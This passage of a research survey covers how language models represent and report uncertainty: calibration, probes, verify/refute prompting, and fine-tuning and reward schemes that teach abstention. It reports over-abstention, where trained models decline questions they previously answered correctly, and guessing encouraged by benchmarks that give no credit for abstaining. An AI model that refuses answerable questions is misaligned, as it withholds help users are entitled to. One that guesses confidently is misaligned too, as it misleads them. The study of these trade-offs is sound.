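In the medical tests of Jev and GPT-6 Sol, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also recorded the probability that each model gave its chosen option. Jev produces these probabilities directly, while GPT-6 Sol wrote them as part of its answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by probability and averaged the gap between stated probability and accuracy, weighted by group size. On MetaMedQA, the results for Jev and for GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning were:

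| | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| AURC | 0.087 | 0.070 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 | 52.9% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy at that threshold | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol and better at ranking its own answers, but its AURC was worse because it made more errors (346, compared with 237).

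Calibration still matters to someone who uses the threshold λ/(1 + λ) without adjusting it. At λ = 9 the threshold is 0.9, and by the figures in the table, Jev would earn about 0.18 points per question, while GPT-6 Sol would lose about 0.38. GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its wrong answers, compared with 48 for Jev. But at a stricter threshold, GPT-6 Sol answered 52.8% of the questions with 94.2% accuracy and would earn about 0.22 points per question, slightly more than Jev would at 0.9.

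A developer with local test data can therefore correct poor calibration, sometimes easily. On three tests, Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with human feedback by changing one setting, the temperature, which made all its probabilities less extreme. Poor ranking is harder to fix. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Jev and GPT-6 Sol had similar calibration errors (0.105 and 0.084) but very different AURCs (0.303 and 0.080). Even among the 17% of answers in which Jev was most confident, about a quarter were wrong.

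Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not test whether Jev's low probabilities could identify the unanswerable questions, on which it rarely chose "I don't know".

### How the amount of evidence gets lost

A probability of 0.5 fits both balanced evidence and none, partly because of how a language model computes probabilities. The model first gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function. If "true" has logit a, "false" has logit b and no other token matters,

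P(true) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall scale, so logits of 8 and 8 give the same probability, 0.5, as logits of 0 and 0. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes the poor performance of probability-based scores to this loss.

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) proposes keeping the scale by treating the largest positive logits as amounts of evidence. The first pair would then total 16 and the second 0. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and ordinary training scores only the probabilities, so training gives the total no fixed meaning. The total may still be useful, but experiments would have to show that.

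Statisticians often represent the amount of evidence with a distribution over possible probabilities. For the two coins described earlier, both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.005 for the coin with 10,000 tosses and 0.29 for the untested one. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model's beliefs about scientific hypotheses. Balanced evidence should produce a narrow distribution around 0.5, and a lack of relevant evidence should produce a wide one.

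### Ignorance and unpredictable text

A model can also be uncertain because what it is predicting is unpredictable. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that no further knowledge would remove aleatoric. A standard formula separates them by imagining many versions of a model, each with plausible weights θ:

H(y) = I(y; θ) + average of H(y | θ).

H(y) is the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction. The last term, the aleatoric part, is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The difference, I(y; θ), is the epistemic part and measures how much the versions disagree. If one version gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both give it 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it is epistemic.

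The calculation needs many versions of a model, and developers usually train only one. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that nobody has a practical way to estimate the epistemic term for models of this size. Two versions could also both give the claim a score of 0.5 because neither has learned anything about it, and the formula would then count their ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty.

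A language model can be uncertain about the next word because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because many words would fit (aleatoric uncertainty). Anyone who knows the answer is nearly certain what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in", while "Vänern is" has many natural continuations. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) separated the two kinds by using a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They took places in new Wikipedia articles where LLaMA 7B was uncertain, with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the 65-billion-parameter version was almost certain of the next token, and aleatoric if that version's entropy was also 2 to 3 bits.

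A linear probe on the small model's hidden states predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.93. A cut-off on the small model's own entropy scored only 0.54, which is unsurprising because the researchers had restricted that entropy to a narrow range. The probe also worked on other kinds of text, with an AUROC of 0.79 on code. Accuracy fell from 85% to about 75% when the researchers included the cases in between, where the larger model was neither nearly certain nor as uncertain as the small one.

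The small model's hidden states therefore contain information about whether a better model could predict what comes next. But the labels are least reliable for obscure facts that neither model has learned, because both models are uncertain and the method labels the missing knowledge as aleatoric.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model. They showed the small model a copy of the text with one possible continuation filled in, then asked it to continue the original. They reasoned that a model that lacks a fact will copy the hint, while one that expects many continuations will not. The AUROC was 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models but at most 0.54 for Pythia models, so the method does not work for every model.

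### Several right answers, or several questions

The division into two types is too coarse for users' questions. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions for *Why Don't You Know?*. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers (for example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 confidence scores on five models from 2024 and 2025. They measured how well each score identified the answers to reject, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

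All 16 scores did best on questions with a single answer. Semantic entropy, for example, scored 0.59 on these, 0.43 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions.

Questions with several right answers and vague questions caused opposite errors. A model that knows N equally good answers may give each a probability of 1/N. Its uncertainty about any one of them, measured as −log(1/N), is then log N, so it looks more ignorant the more right answers it knows. With vague questions, the models usually settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the scores showed less uncertainty than they did for ordinary wrong answers. Uncertainty scores therefore can't prove that a model lacks knowledge when they are high, or that a question has an answer when they are low. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*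 (2026) found that adding information about a question's ambiguity made errors easier to predict in every setting it tested.

Braun and colleagues look for the cause of uncertainty inside the model. They define four directions in the hidden states, for ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each, they choose one set of words that express that kind of uncertainty and another set that express the matching certainty. They calculate the direction that makes the model more likely to write each word, average the directions within each set, and subtract one average from the other. If the directions work as intended, the ones for incomplete information and conflicting evidence separate two of Belnap's values, neither and both.

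In one example, Qwen3.5 was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. Its answer began "No, William Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness", which opens like a denial but then reports missing information. Incompleteness was the strongest category while the model wrote that Shakespeare had left the point open. Conflicting evidence became the strongest when the model described Hamlet's love for Ophelia and his cruelty to her.

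Braun and colleagues also compared hidden states for pairs of prompts in which one prompt created a particular kind of uncertainty without naming it. Missing information made words such as "cannot" and "unable" more likely, while conflicting evidence made "controversial" more likely. This suggests that the models represent missing information and conflicting evidence differently. However, the main tests measure only how well a combined score predicts errors. That score reached an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.70 for the best alternative. The method also sets the four directions at right angles to one another, so some of the separation between them comes from the method itself.

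### Asking for both sides

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) measure support for and against each claim by asking the model two questions, a method they first published in 2025. One prompt asks the model to verify the claim and end with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The other asks it to refute the claim and end with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". They repeat each prompt and take the majority verdict. The pair of verdicts has the same four possible values as Belnap's logic, and the system abstains on "neither" and "both".

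Allen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that America was discovered in 1492:

1. Asked to verify it, the model replied that the date fits the history of European exploration but leaves out other people's discovery of the Americas. It ended with "CANNOT VERIFY", so the first value is 0.
2. Asked to refute it, the model mentioned Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers, but added that the date is not a contradiction from a European point of view. It ended with "CANNOT REFUTE", so the second value is 0.
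3. The pair is ⟨0, 0⟩, or "neither", and the system abstains.

Allen and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's knowledge, but the model gave the relevant history in both replies and had trouble with the word "discovered". "I don't know" would be misleading here, and asking which discovery the user means would be better. A pair of ⟨0, 0⟩ can therefore come from an ambiguous claim as well as an unknown one.

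The test used 400 claims from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the claims in each set were true. The test compared the method with a one-sided prompt that asked only whether a claim was true or false. The accuracy measure was macro F1, which scores each verdict on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores. A perfect score is 1. The test covered six models from 2024 and 2025, three larger and three smaller.

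| Models and questions | F1, one-sided | F1, two-sided | Coverage, two-sided | Seconds per claim, one-sided | Seconds per claim, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, GPQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% | 12.4 | 36.7 |
| Larger, SimpleQA | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% | 12.3 | 32.8 |
| Smaller, GPQA | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% | 13.4 | 34.8 |
| Smaller, SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% | 11.4 | 30.3 |

Two-sided evaluation raised F1 by about 0.06 on average, but it abstained on 41% to 50% of the claims, took 2.6 to 3 times as long and used about twice as many tokens. The one-sided prompt required a verdict on every claim, including the hardest. Any useful confidence score would also raise accuracy if the system dropped the least certain 40% of its verdicts. Allen and colleagues do not report a fair test, which would compare the two methods when both judge the same share of claims.

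The method's main advantage over a single score should be that it gives a reason for each abstention. This works best when the two sides come from different sources. In a drug-safety demonstration, Allen and colleagues combined a set of logical rules with a language model's judgements and found 92 conflicts. In one, the rules implied that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, which is a dangerous error. The system could flag the conflict and keep reasoning about other drugs.

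The reason is less reliable when both verdicts come from the same model. On SimpleQA, with prompts that asked for reasoning but gave no examples, the GPT models answered "both" for 59% of claims and "neither" for about 0.1%. The Claude models answered "both" for 20% of the same claims and "neither" for 30%. Allen and colleagues attribute "both" to contradictions in what a model has learned, but the GPT models are unlikely to have had conflicting evidence about most of these claims and lacked evidence about almost none. The same pattern would appear if the models tended to verify claims when asked to verify and refute them when asked to refute, and claims they knew nothing about would then look like conflicts.

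## Can examples teach a model to admit ignorance?

Probes and confidence scores measure a model without changing it. Developers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. If enough of those examples pair a question with the answer "I don't know", the model starts to abstain. The difficulty is choosing which questions should get that answer.

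### Replacing wrong answers

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Take a large set of questions with reference answers and put each one to the model, once or several times.
2. Compare the model's answers with the reference answers. Questions it gets right count as known and the others as unknown.
3. For known questions, keep the correct answer as the training target. For unknown ones, make "I don't know" the target.
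4. Fine-tune the model on these targets. If q is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the target, training lowers −Σ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which makes each target token more probable.
5. Put new questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and compare their answers.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced an early version of this procedure in *R-Tuning* (2023). They argued that ordinary fine-tuning encourages guessing because it trains a model to answer every question, including those whose answers it never learned. They ask the model each question once. The main version of their method keeps the reference answer in every example and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Another version replaces the answer, as in step 3.

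The replacement version used a list of 16 phrases, including "There is much debate", "There is no known case" and "It is impossible to know". These phrases describe the state of human knowledge, not the model's, so the training led a model to make a false claim about the world when it lacked an answer. When asked where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that it was impossible to know, although he is known to have died in Paris.

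### Labels for one model

Labels that mark questions as known or unknown are correct only for the model whose answers were used to make them. On one set of factual questions, the three models that Zhang and colleagues used got 36%, 38% and 42% right before fine-tuning, so each needs its own list of unknown questions. Some of the strongest model's labels would train the weakest to state facts it has not learned, while some of the weakest model's labels would train the strongest to say it does not know facts it has learned.

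In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measured the harm of training a model to give answers it doesn't know. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the reference answers to 8,000 trivia questions, including the roughly 25% it was unlikely to know. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to 87.7%. When they instead trained the model to answer "I don't know" to the unknown questions, accuracy on the easy ones was 95.9%. Training on facts the model lacked had apparently taught it to guess, even on questions it could answer.

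The second mistake causes over-abstention and trains the model to misreport what it knows. How often each mistake occurs depends on the rule for calling a question known. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers and required only one to be right. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) sets its threshold at 1.0, the highest level of confidence. If a model is guessing and has a 20% chance of being right each time, the chance of at least one right answer in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so a rule requiring one right answer would usually count the question as known. But a model that recalls a fact 90% of the time gives ten right answers in a row only 35% of the time, so a rule requiring all ten would usually train it to say it doesn't know that fact.

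### Abstention, over-abstention and transfer

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of training example. The simplest used either an answer or "I don't know". Another began each known answer with a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident", chosen according to the share of sampled answers that were right. A third included all ten samples for each question, with "I don't know" in place of every wrong one. They trained on questions from TriviaQA and also tested on Non-AmbigQA, a different set drawn from people's search queries.

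| Method | TriviaQA: abstained on unknown | TriviaQA: over-abstention | Non-AmbigQA: abstained on unknown | Non-AmbigQA: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Confidence in words | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% |
| All ten samples | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% |

Training on all ten samples made the model abstain most often on unknown questions, but on the new set it also made the model decline almost a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly before.

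Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about. The simplest training raised abstention on these questions to only 34%. A version that stated its confidence as a number abstained on 87% of them and on just 5% of the easy questions. It may have distinguished what it knew from what it didn't, but it could also have achieved these results by recognising questions about scientific papers.

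Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing unknown questions is a "meta-skill" that transfers across tasks. They don't report over-abstention directly, but we can estimate it from their figures for the replacement version. On new questions about the subjects used in training, their largest model was right 41.5% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it answered 44.0% of the questions, and the original model had been right on 78.5% of those. The fine-tuned model therefore still answered questions that the original had gotten right in 0.440 × 0.785, or 34.5%, of all cases. It declined the remaining 7.0% that the original had answered correctly, which gives an over-abstention rate of 7.0 / 41.5, or about 17%.

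On subjects left out of the training, the same calculation gives 40%. The model's abstention rate on questions it had previously answered wrongly barely changed, from 84% to 86%. Its caution transferred to the new subjects much better than its ability to tell questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

### Llama 3's factuality stage

Meta used a similar procedure in a commercial model family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stage of later training designed to make the model "know what it knows" rather than to add facts:

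1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers against the passage.
5. Have it also grade how informative they are.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have it write a refusal to use as the training target.

This makes the labels specific to Llama 3. The questions it doesn't know are also about material in its training data that it failed to retain or recall, so the developers don't need to invent names. Meta also added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where the pretraining data often contain contradictory or incorrect statements. These cases are closer to Belnap's "both" than to "neither".

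The section on this stage gives no measurement of its effect, but Kazei offers indirect evidence. Kazei fitted probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then tested them on other question sets without refitting. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its margin over a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed, and the published accounts of those models describe no comparable stage. The three models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

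### What newer methods have changed

Recent work has mostly focused on choosing better training examples. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that labels based on whether the model answers correctly are least reliable for questions it half knows. They train a linear probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether it will answer correctly. A question's distance from the probe's boundary is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, where x is the hidden state and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. They keep only the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary and assign "I don't know" to those the probe predicts the model will get wrong.

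An and colleagues use a score out of 100 that combines performance on known and unknown questions. With Qwen3-8B, their method scored 77.6 on TriviaQA and 61.6 on search queries, compared with 75.0 and 58.7 for R-Tuning. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave only 73.2 on TriviaQA, which supports their diagnosis. A simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten samples or in none, scored 76.2 and 60.0, achieving about half of the improvement without a probe.

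Changing a small number of fine-tuning examples can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which examples most affect abstention, then rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the data. Replacing them with abstentions made four open models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with direct answers had the opposite effect. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a weaker effect, while deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect. The rewriting did not depend on whether the model knew the answer, so the method controls how often a model abstains but does not teach it when to abstain.

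The proportion of "I don't know" examples also matters. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and found that raising the share with real answers increased both correct and wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to say "I don't know" either to questions it had got wrong or to a random 30% of questions, before a further stage of reward-based training. On maths problems, the model with error-based labels ended up with 21% right and 34% wrong, compared with 35% right and 26% wrong for the model with random labels. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the proportion, because the error-based labels had left the model abstaining about 60% of the time. Their comparison changed both the proportion and the choice of questions, so it does not show that random labels are better.

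*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a pair of models fine-tuned to abstain, on questions with retrieved documents:

| | Correct abstention, before → after | Accuracy on answerable questions, before → after | Answerable questions attempted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | 36% → 89% | 49% → 23% | 44% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 57% → 90% | 58% → 25% | 43% |

The smaller model declined 395 of about 700 answerable questions, and before fine-tuning it had answered 43% of those correctly. By these figures, fine-tuning made each model abstain on about half of the questions it could previously answer. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving that trade-off. An and colleagues likewise suggest that this kind of training cannot eliminate both over-abstention and wrong answers.

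### A dataset with four cells

All these methods teach a choice between answering and abstaining. To teach the difference between "I don't know" and "that is false", a dataset should cross two properties: whether the model can settle a claim and whether the claim is true. Suppose a model has learned who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 2016 ceremony but not at the 1968 one, a question that Qwen3-1.7B got wrong in Kazei's test:

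| Claim about the Best Actor award | Truth | Can the model settle it? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo DiCaprio won it at the 2016 ceremony | True | Yes | Yes |
| Matt Damon won it at the 2016 ceremony | False | Yes | No |
| Rod Steiger won it at the 1968 ceremony | True | No | I don't know |
| Paul Newman won it at the 1968 ceremony | False | No | I don't know |

Suppose a developer trains the model on the two 2016 claims but replaces the 1968 ones with claims about invented people, such as "Tavik Orsun was born in Lisbon". The model could fit every example with the rule "abstain if the name is unfamiliar, otherwise answer yes or no". This rule would be easy to learn because some models already have features for unfamiliar names. But it fails on both 1968 claims, where all the names are familiar. The model would have learned to detect unfamiliar names instead of recognising that it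 lacked the fact, much as Qiu and colleagues' fact-checking models learned to recognise a blank marker.

The four claims also expose other shortcuts. A model that denies everything it cannot support gets the 2016 claims right and the 1968 ones wrong, while a model that always abstains does the reverse. The 1968 claims must include both a true and a false one so that the model can't learn to treat "unknown" as meaning "false".

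An and colleagues' results are consistent with the worry about names. With their method, Qwen3-8B abstained on 95% of questions about invented entities, up from 78% with R-Tuning, but on only 68% of questions with false premises about familiar things. An and colleagues suggest that familiar entities create an illusion of knowledge. *PhantomBench* reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. That supports using invented concepts in tests, but it doesn't show that training on them would teach a model to admit when it lacks facts about familiar people.

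To build the dataset for a particular model, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect recorded facts and make a false partner for each by substituting another answer of the same type.
2. Sample the model's answers to the underlying question and ask it to judge both claims. Count a pair as settled if the model is consistently right, and as unsettled if its answers vary and none is right.
3. Leave out the cases in between, and set aside questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It may have learned something false, and its hidden states may give little sign of this, since Cheang and colleagues conclude that they mainly reflect recall of knowledge rather than truth.
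4. Balance names, dates, subjects and wording between settled and unsettled claims, including some that the model can reject despite an unfamiliar name. A classifier that sees only the text should do little better than chance at telling the two groups apart.
5. Keep whole subjects out of training, and report "yes", "no" and "I don't know" separately for each cell.

A useful control would be to train the model on another model's labels. If it learned to abstain as well as it does when trained on its own labels, the training would probably have taught it which claims are generally obscure rather than which facts it lacks.

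Step 5 matters because existing scores often treat admitting ignorance and denying a claim as the same reply. When a prompt describes a hypothetical meeting between two historical figures, *HALoGEN* (2025) counts a denial that the meeting took place as an abstention. Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as a success both for a question about the lifespan of an invented creature and for one about why mice can catch cats, though a model that knows mice don't catch cats should correct the second question's premise.

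No published dataset appears to cover all four cells (true or false, known or unknown) for training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) covers the two known cells. It pairs true and false claims with the same subject and wording, and keeps a pair only if the model being tested judges both correctly. But it was designed to study the model's internal workings, not to teach abstention. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts questions into four knowledge states, but trains the model only to give correct answers or refuse. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* comes closest, with statements labelled true, false or neither. It correctly defines an unknown claim as "neither", meaning that the model's knowledge gives too little support for the claim or its negation. But this single label does not separate unknown claims that are true from those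 that are false, and a model can still guess the label from unfamiliar names.

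## Can rewards teach a model to report its ignorance accurately?

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model write its own replies instead of showing it which reply to give. They score the replies and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", but what it learns depends on how that reply is scored compared with a wrong answer.

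### How text prediction produces guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. They argue that pretraining makes such errors likely even if the training text contains no errors.

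Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors, such as wrong birthdays, and ask whether each statement is valid. A language model can do this task if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

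error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

If the model misjudges 10% of the statements, the share of its output that is wrong must be at least 20% minus two corrections, which are usually small. The first is |V|/|E|, the number of valid responses divided by the number of wrong ones. For birthdays, each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this correction is less than 0.01. The second, δ, measures a form of miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability cut-off and the share of real text that does.

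A model that wrote only "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its output would not match real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because this mismatch makes the model worse at predicting text. The errors therefore come from predicting text well with limited data. Kalai and colleagues point out that they are not inevitable in every system. A developer could combine a database with a calculator and have the program answer "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer.

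Facts that appear only once in the training data show how large the problem is. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often a question will concern a fact the model has never seen. If this share is s, there are N training examples, and the facts follow no pattern, then with a probability of at least 99%

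error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the limit is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

The theorem counts "I don't know" as valid for every question, including those the model can answer, so it limits wrong answers but doesn't address over-abstention. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier version of the theory had a different limitation because it defined a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore made an error whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. Under this closed-world assumption, a true statement about an obscure village would count as an error if it was missing from Wikipedia. The 2025 version lets researchers choose which statements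 count as errors.

### Grades that favour guessing

Later training could remove these guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage them. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability c of being right earns c points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests end up favouring models that guess.

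"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks in September 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them:

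| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, even the cautious model would score lower than a program that always abstained, because fewer than half of the model's answers were right. The two models also differ in much more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison illustrates the problem with ranking by accuracy but doesn't show what a change in grading would do.

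Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the threshold rule for selective prediction. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula). The best amount of guessing depends on the penalty, so a model that knows the threshold can adapt to it, and the same model could do best at every threshold. A model cannot adapt in this way if the penalty is hidden.

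### How a three-level reward changes a model

TruthRL, which Zhepei Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same idea in training. Its ternary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

TruthRL uses these rewards to update the model's weights through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply gets a reward. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and usually dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

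Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which two are right, two are abstentions and four are wrong:

| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining as much as errors. The ternary reward encourages abstaining here, though less than answering correctly. The difference is clearest when none of the model's replies is correct. If six are wrong and two abstain, the right-or-wrong reward gives all eight 0, so the model learns nothing from the question, whereas the ternary reward makes it more likely to say "I don't know".

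Either method can only make replies that the model already produces more likely. If none of the eight replies to a question is an abstention, the reward for abstaining has no effect on that question.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Jha and colleagues varied a for two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four medical options and "I don't know". The results are percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

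| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the rule's prediction, because the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right. In the lower rows, the two models respond very differently to the same reward. Before training, Granite was right on 47% of the questions and Qwen on 68%. Granite began to abstain on most questions as soon as the threshold passed its average accuracy, and at a reward of 0.3 it stopped answering. At a reward of 0, about 70% of the few answers it still gave were right, so it could distinguish its better answers from its worse ones to some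 extent. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

Before training, Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems, and training it with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining produced no abstentions. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong, the same reward led it to abstain on 81% of problems. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 96% and got 2% right, although the original model had solved about half.

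In other experiments, changing the reward had almost no effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models and three sets of factual questions. In theory, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the share of questions answered fell only from 79% to 77%. The share varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth it varied by about 7 points in the wrong direction, with the model answering more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher.

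Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the explanation. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, this step cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards, so abstaining gets the same advantage whether it earns −0.5 or 0.5. The same happens in a group with only right answers and abstentions, so the exact reward matters only when all three kinds of reply occur together. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Jha and colleagues also trained with GRPO and saw large changes, though their models, questions and training settings were all different.

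Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the push towards abstaining for each question. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the model's attempted answers in the group that were right. In the group of eight above, two of six attempts were right, so p̂ is 1/3 and the advantage of "I don't know" rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If five of the six had been right, the adjustment would have lowered that advantage by 0.67. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward instead, but that also altered the group's average and weakened the push towards right answers on hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

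The adjustment does not change the threshold below which abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. It is positive when p̂ is below 50% and negative when p̂ is above 50%, which is already the threshold in TruthRL. TIAR therefore strengthens TruthRL's existing incentives. Its measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. They measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. With Llama, TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of 31 sets of questions, which is close to chance.

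The abstract of *TIAR* reports the best F1 in five of six categories. In the detailed results, TIAR alone has the best score in one category with Llama and two with Qwen, and it ties for the best score in one more category with each model. Each result comes from a single training run.

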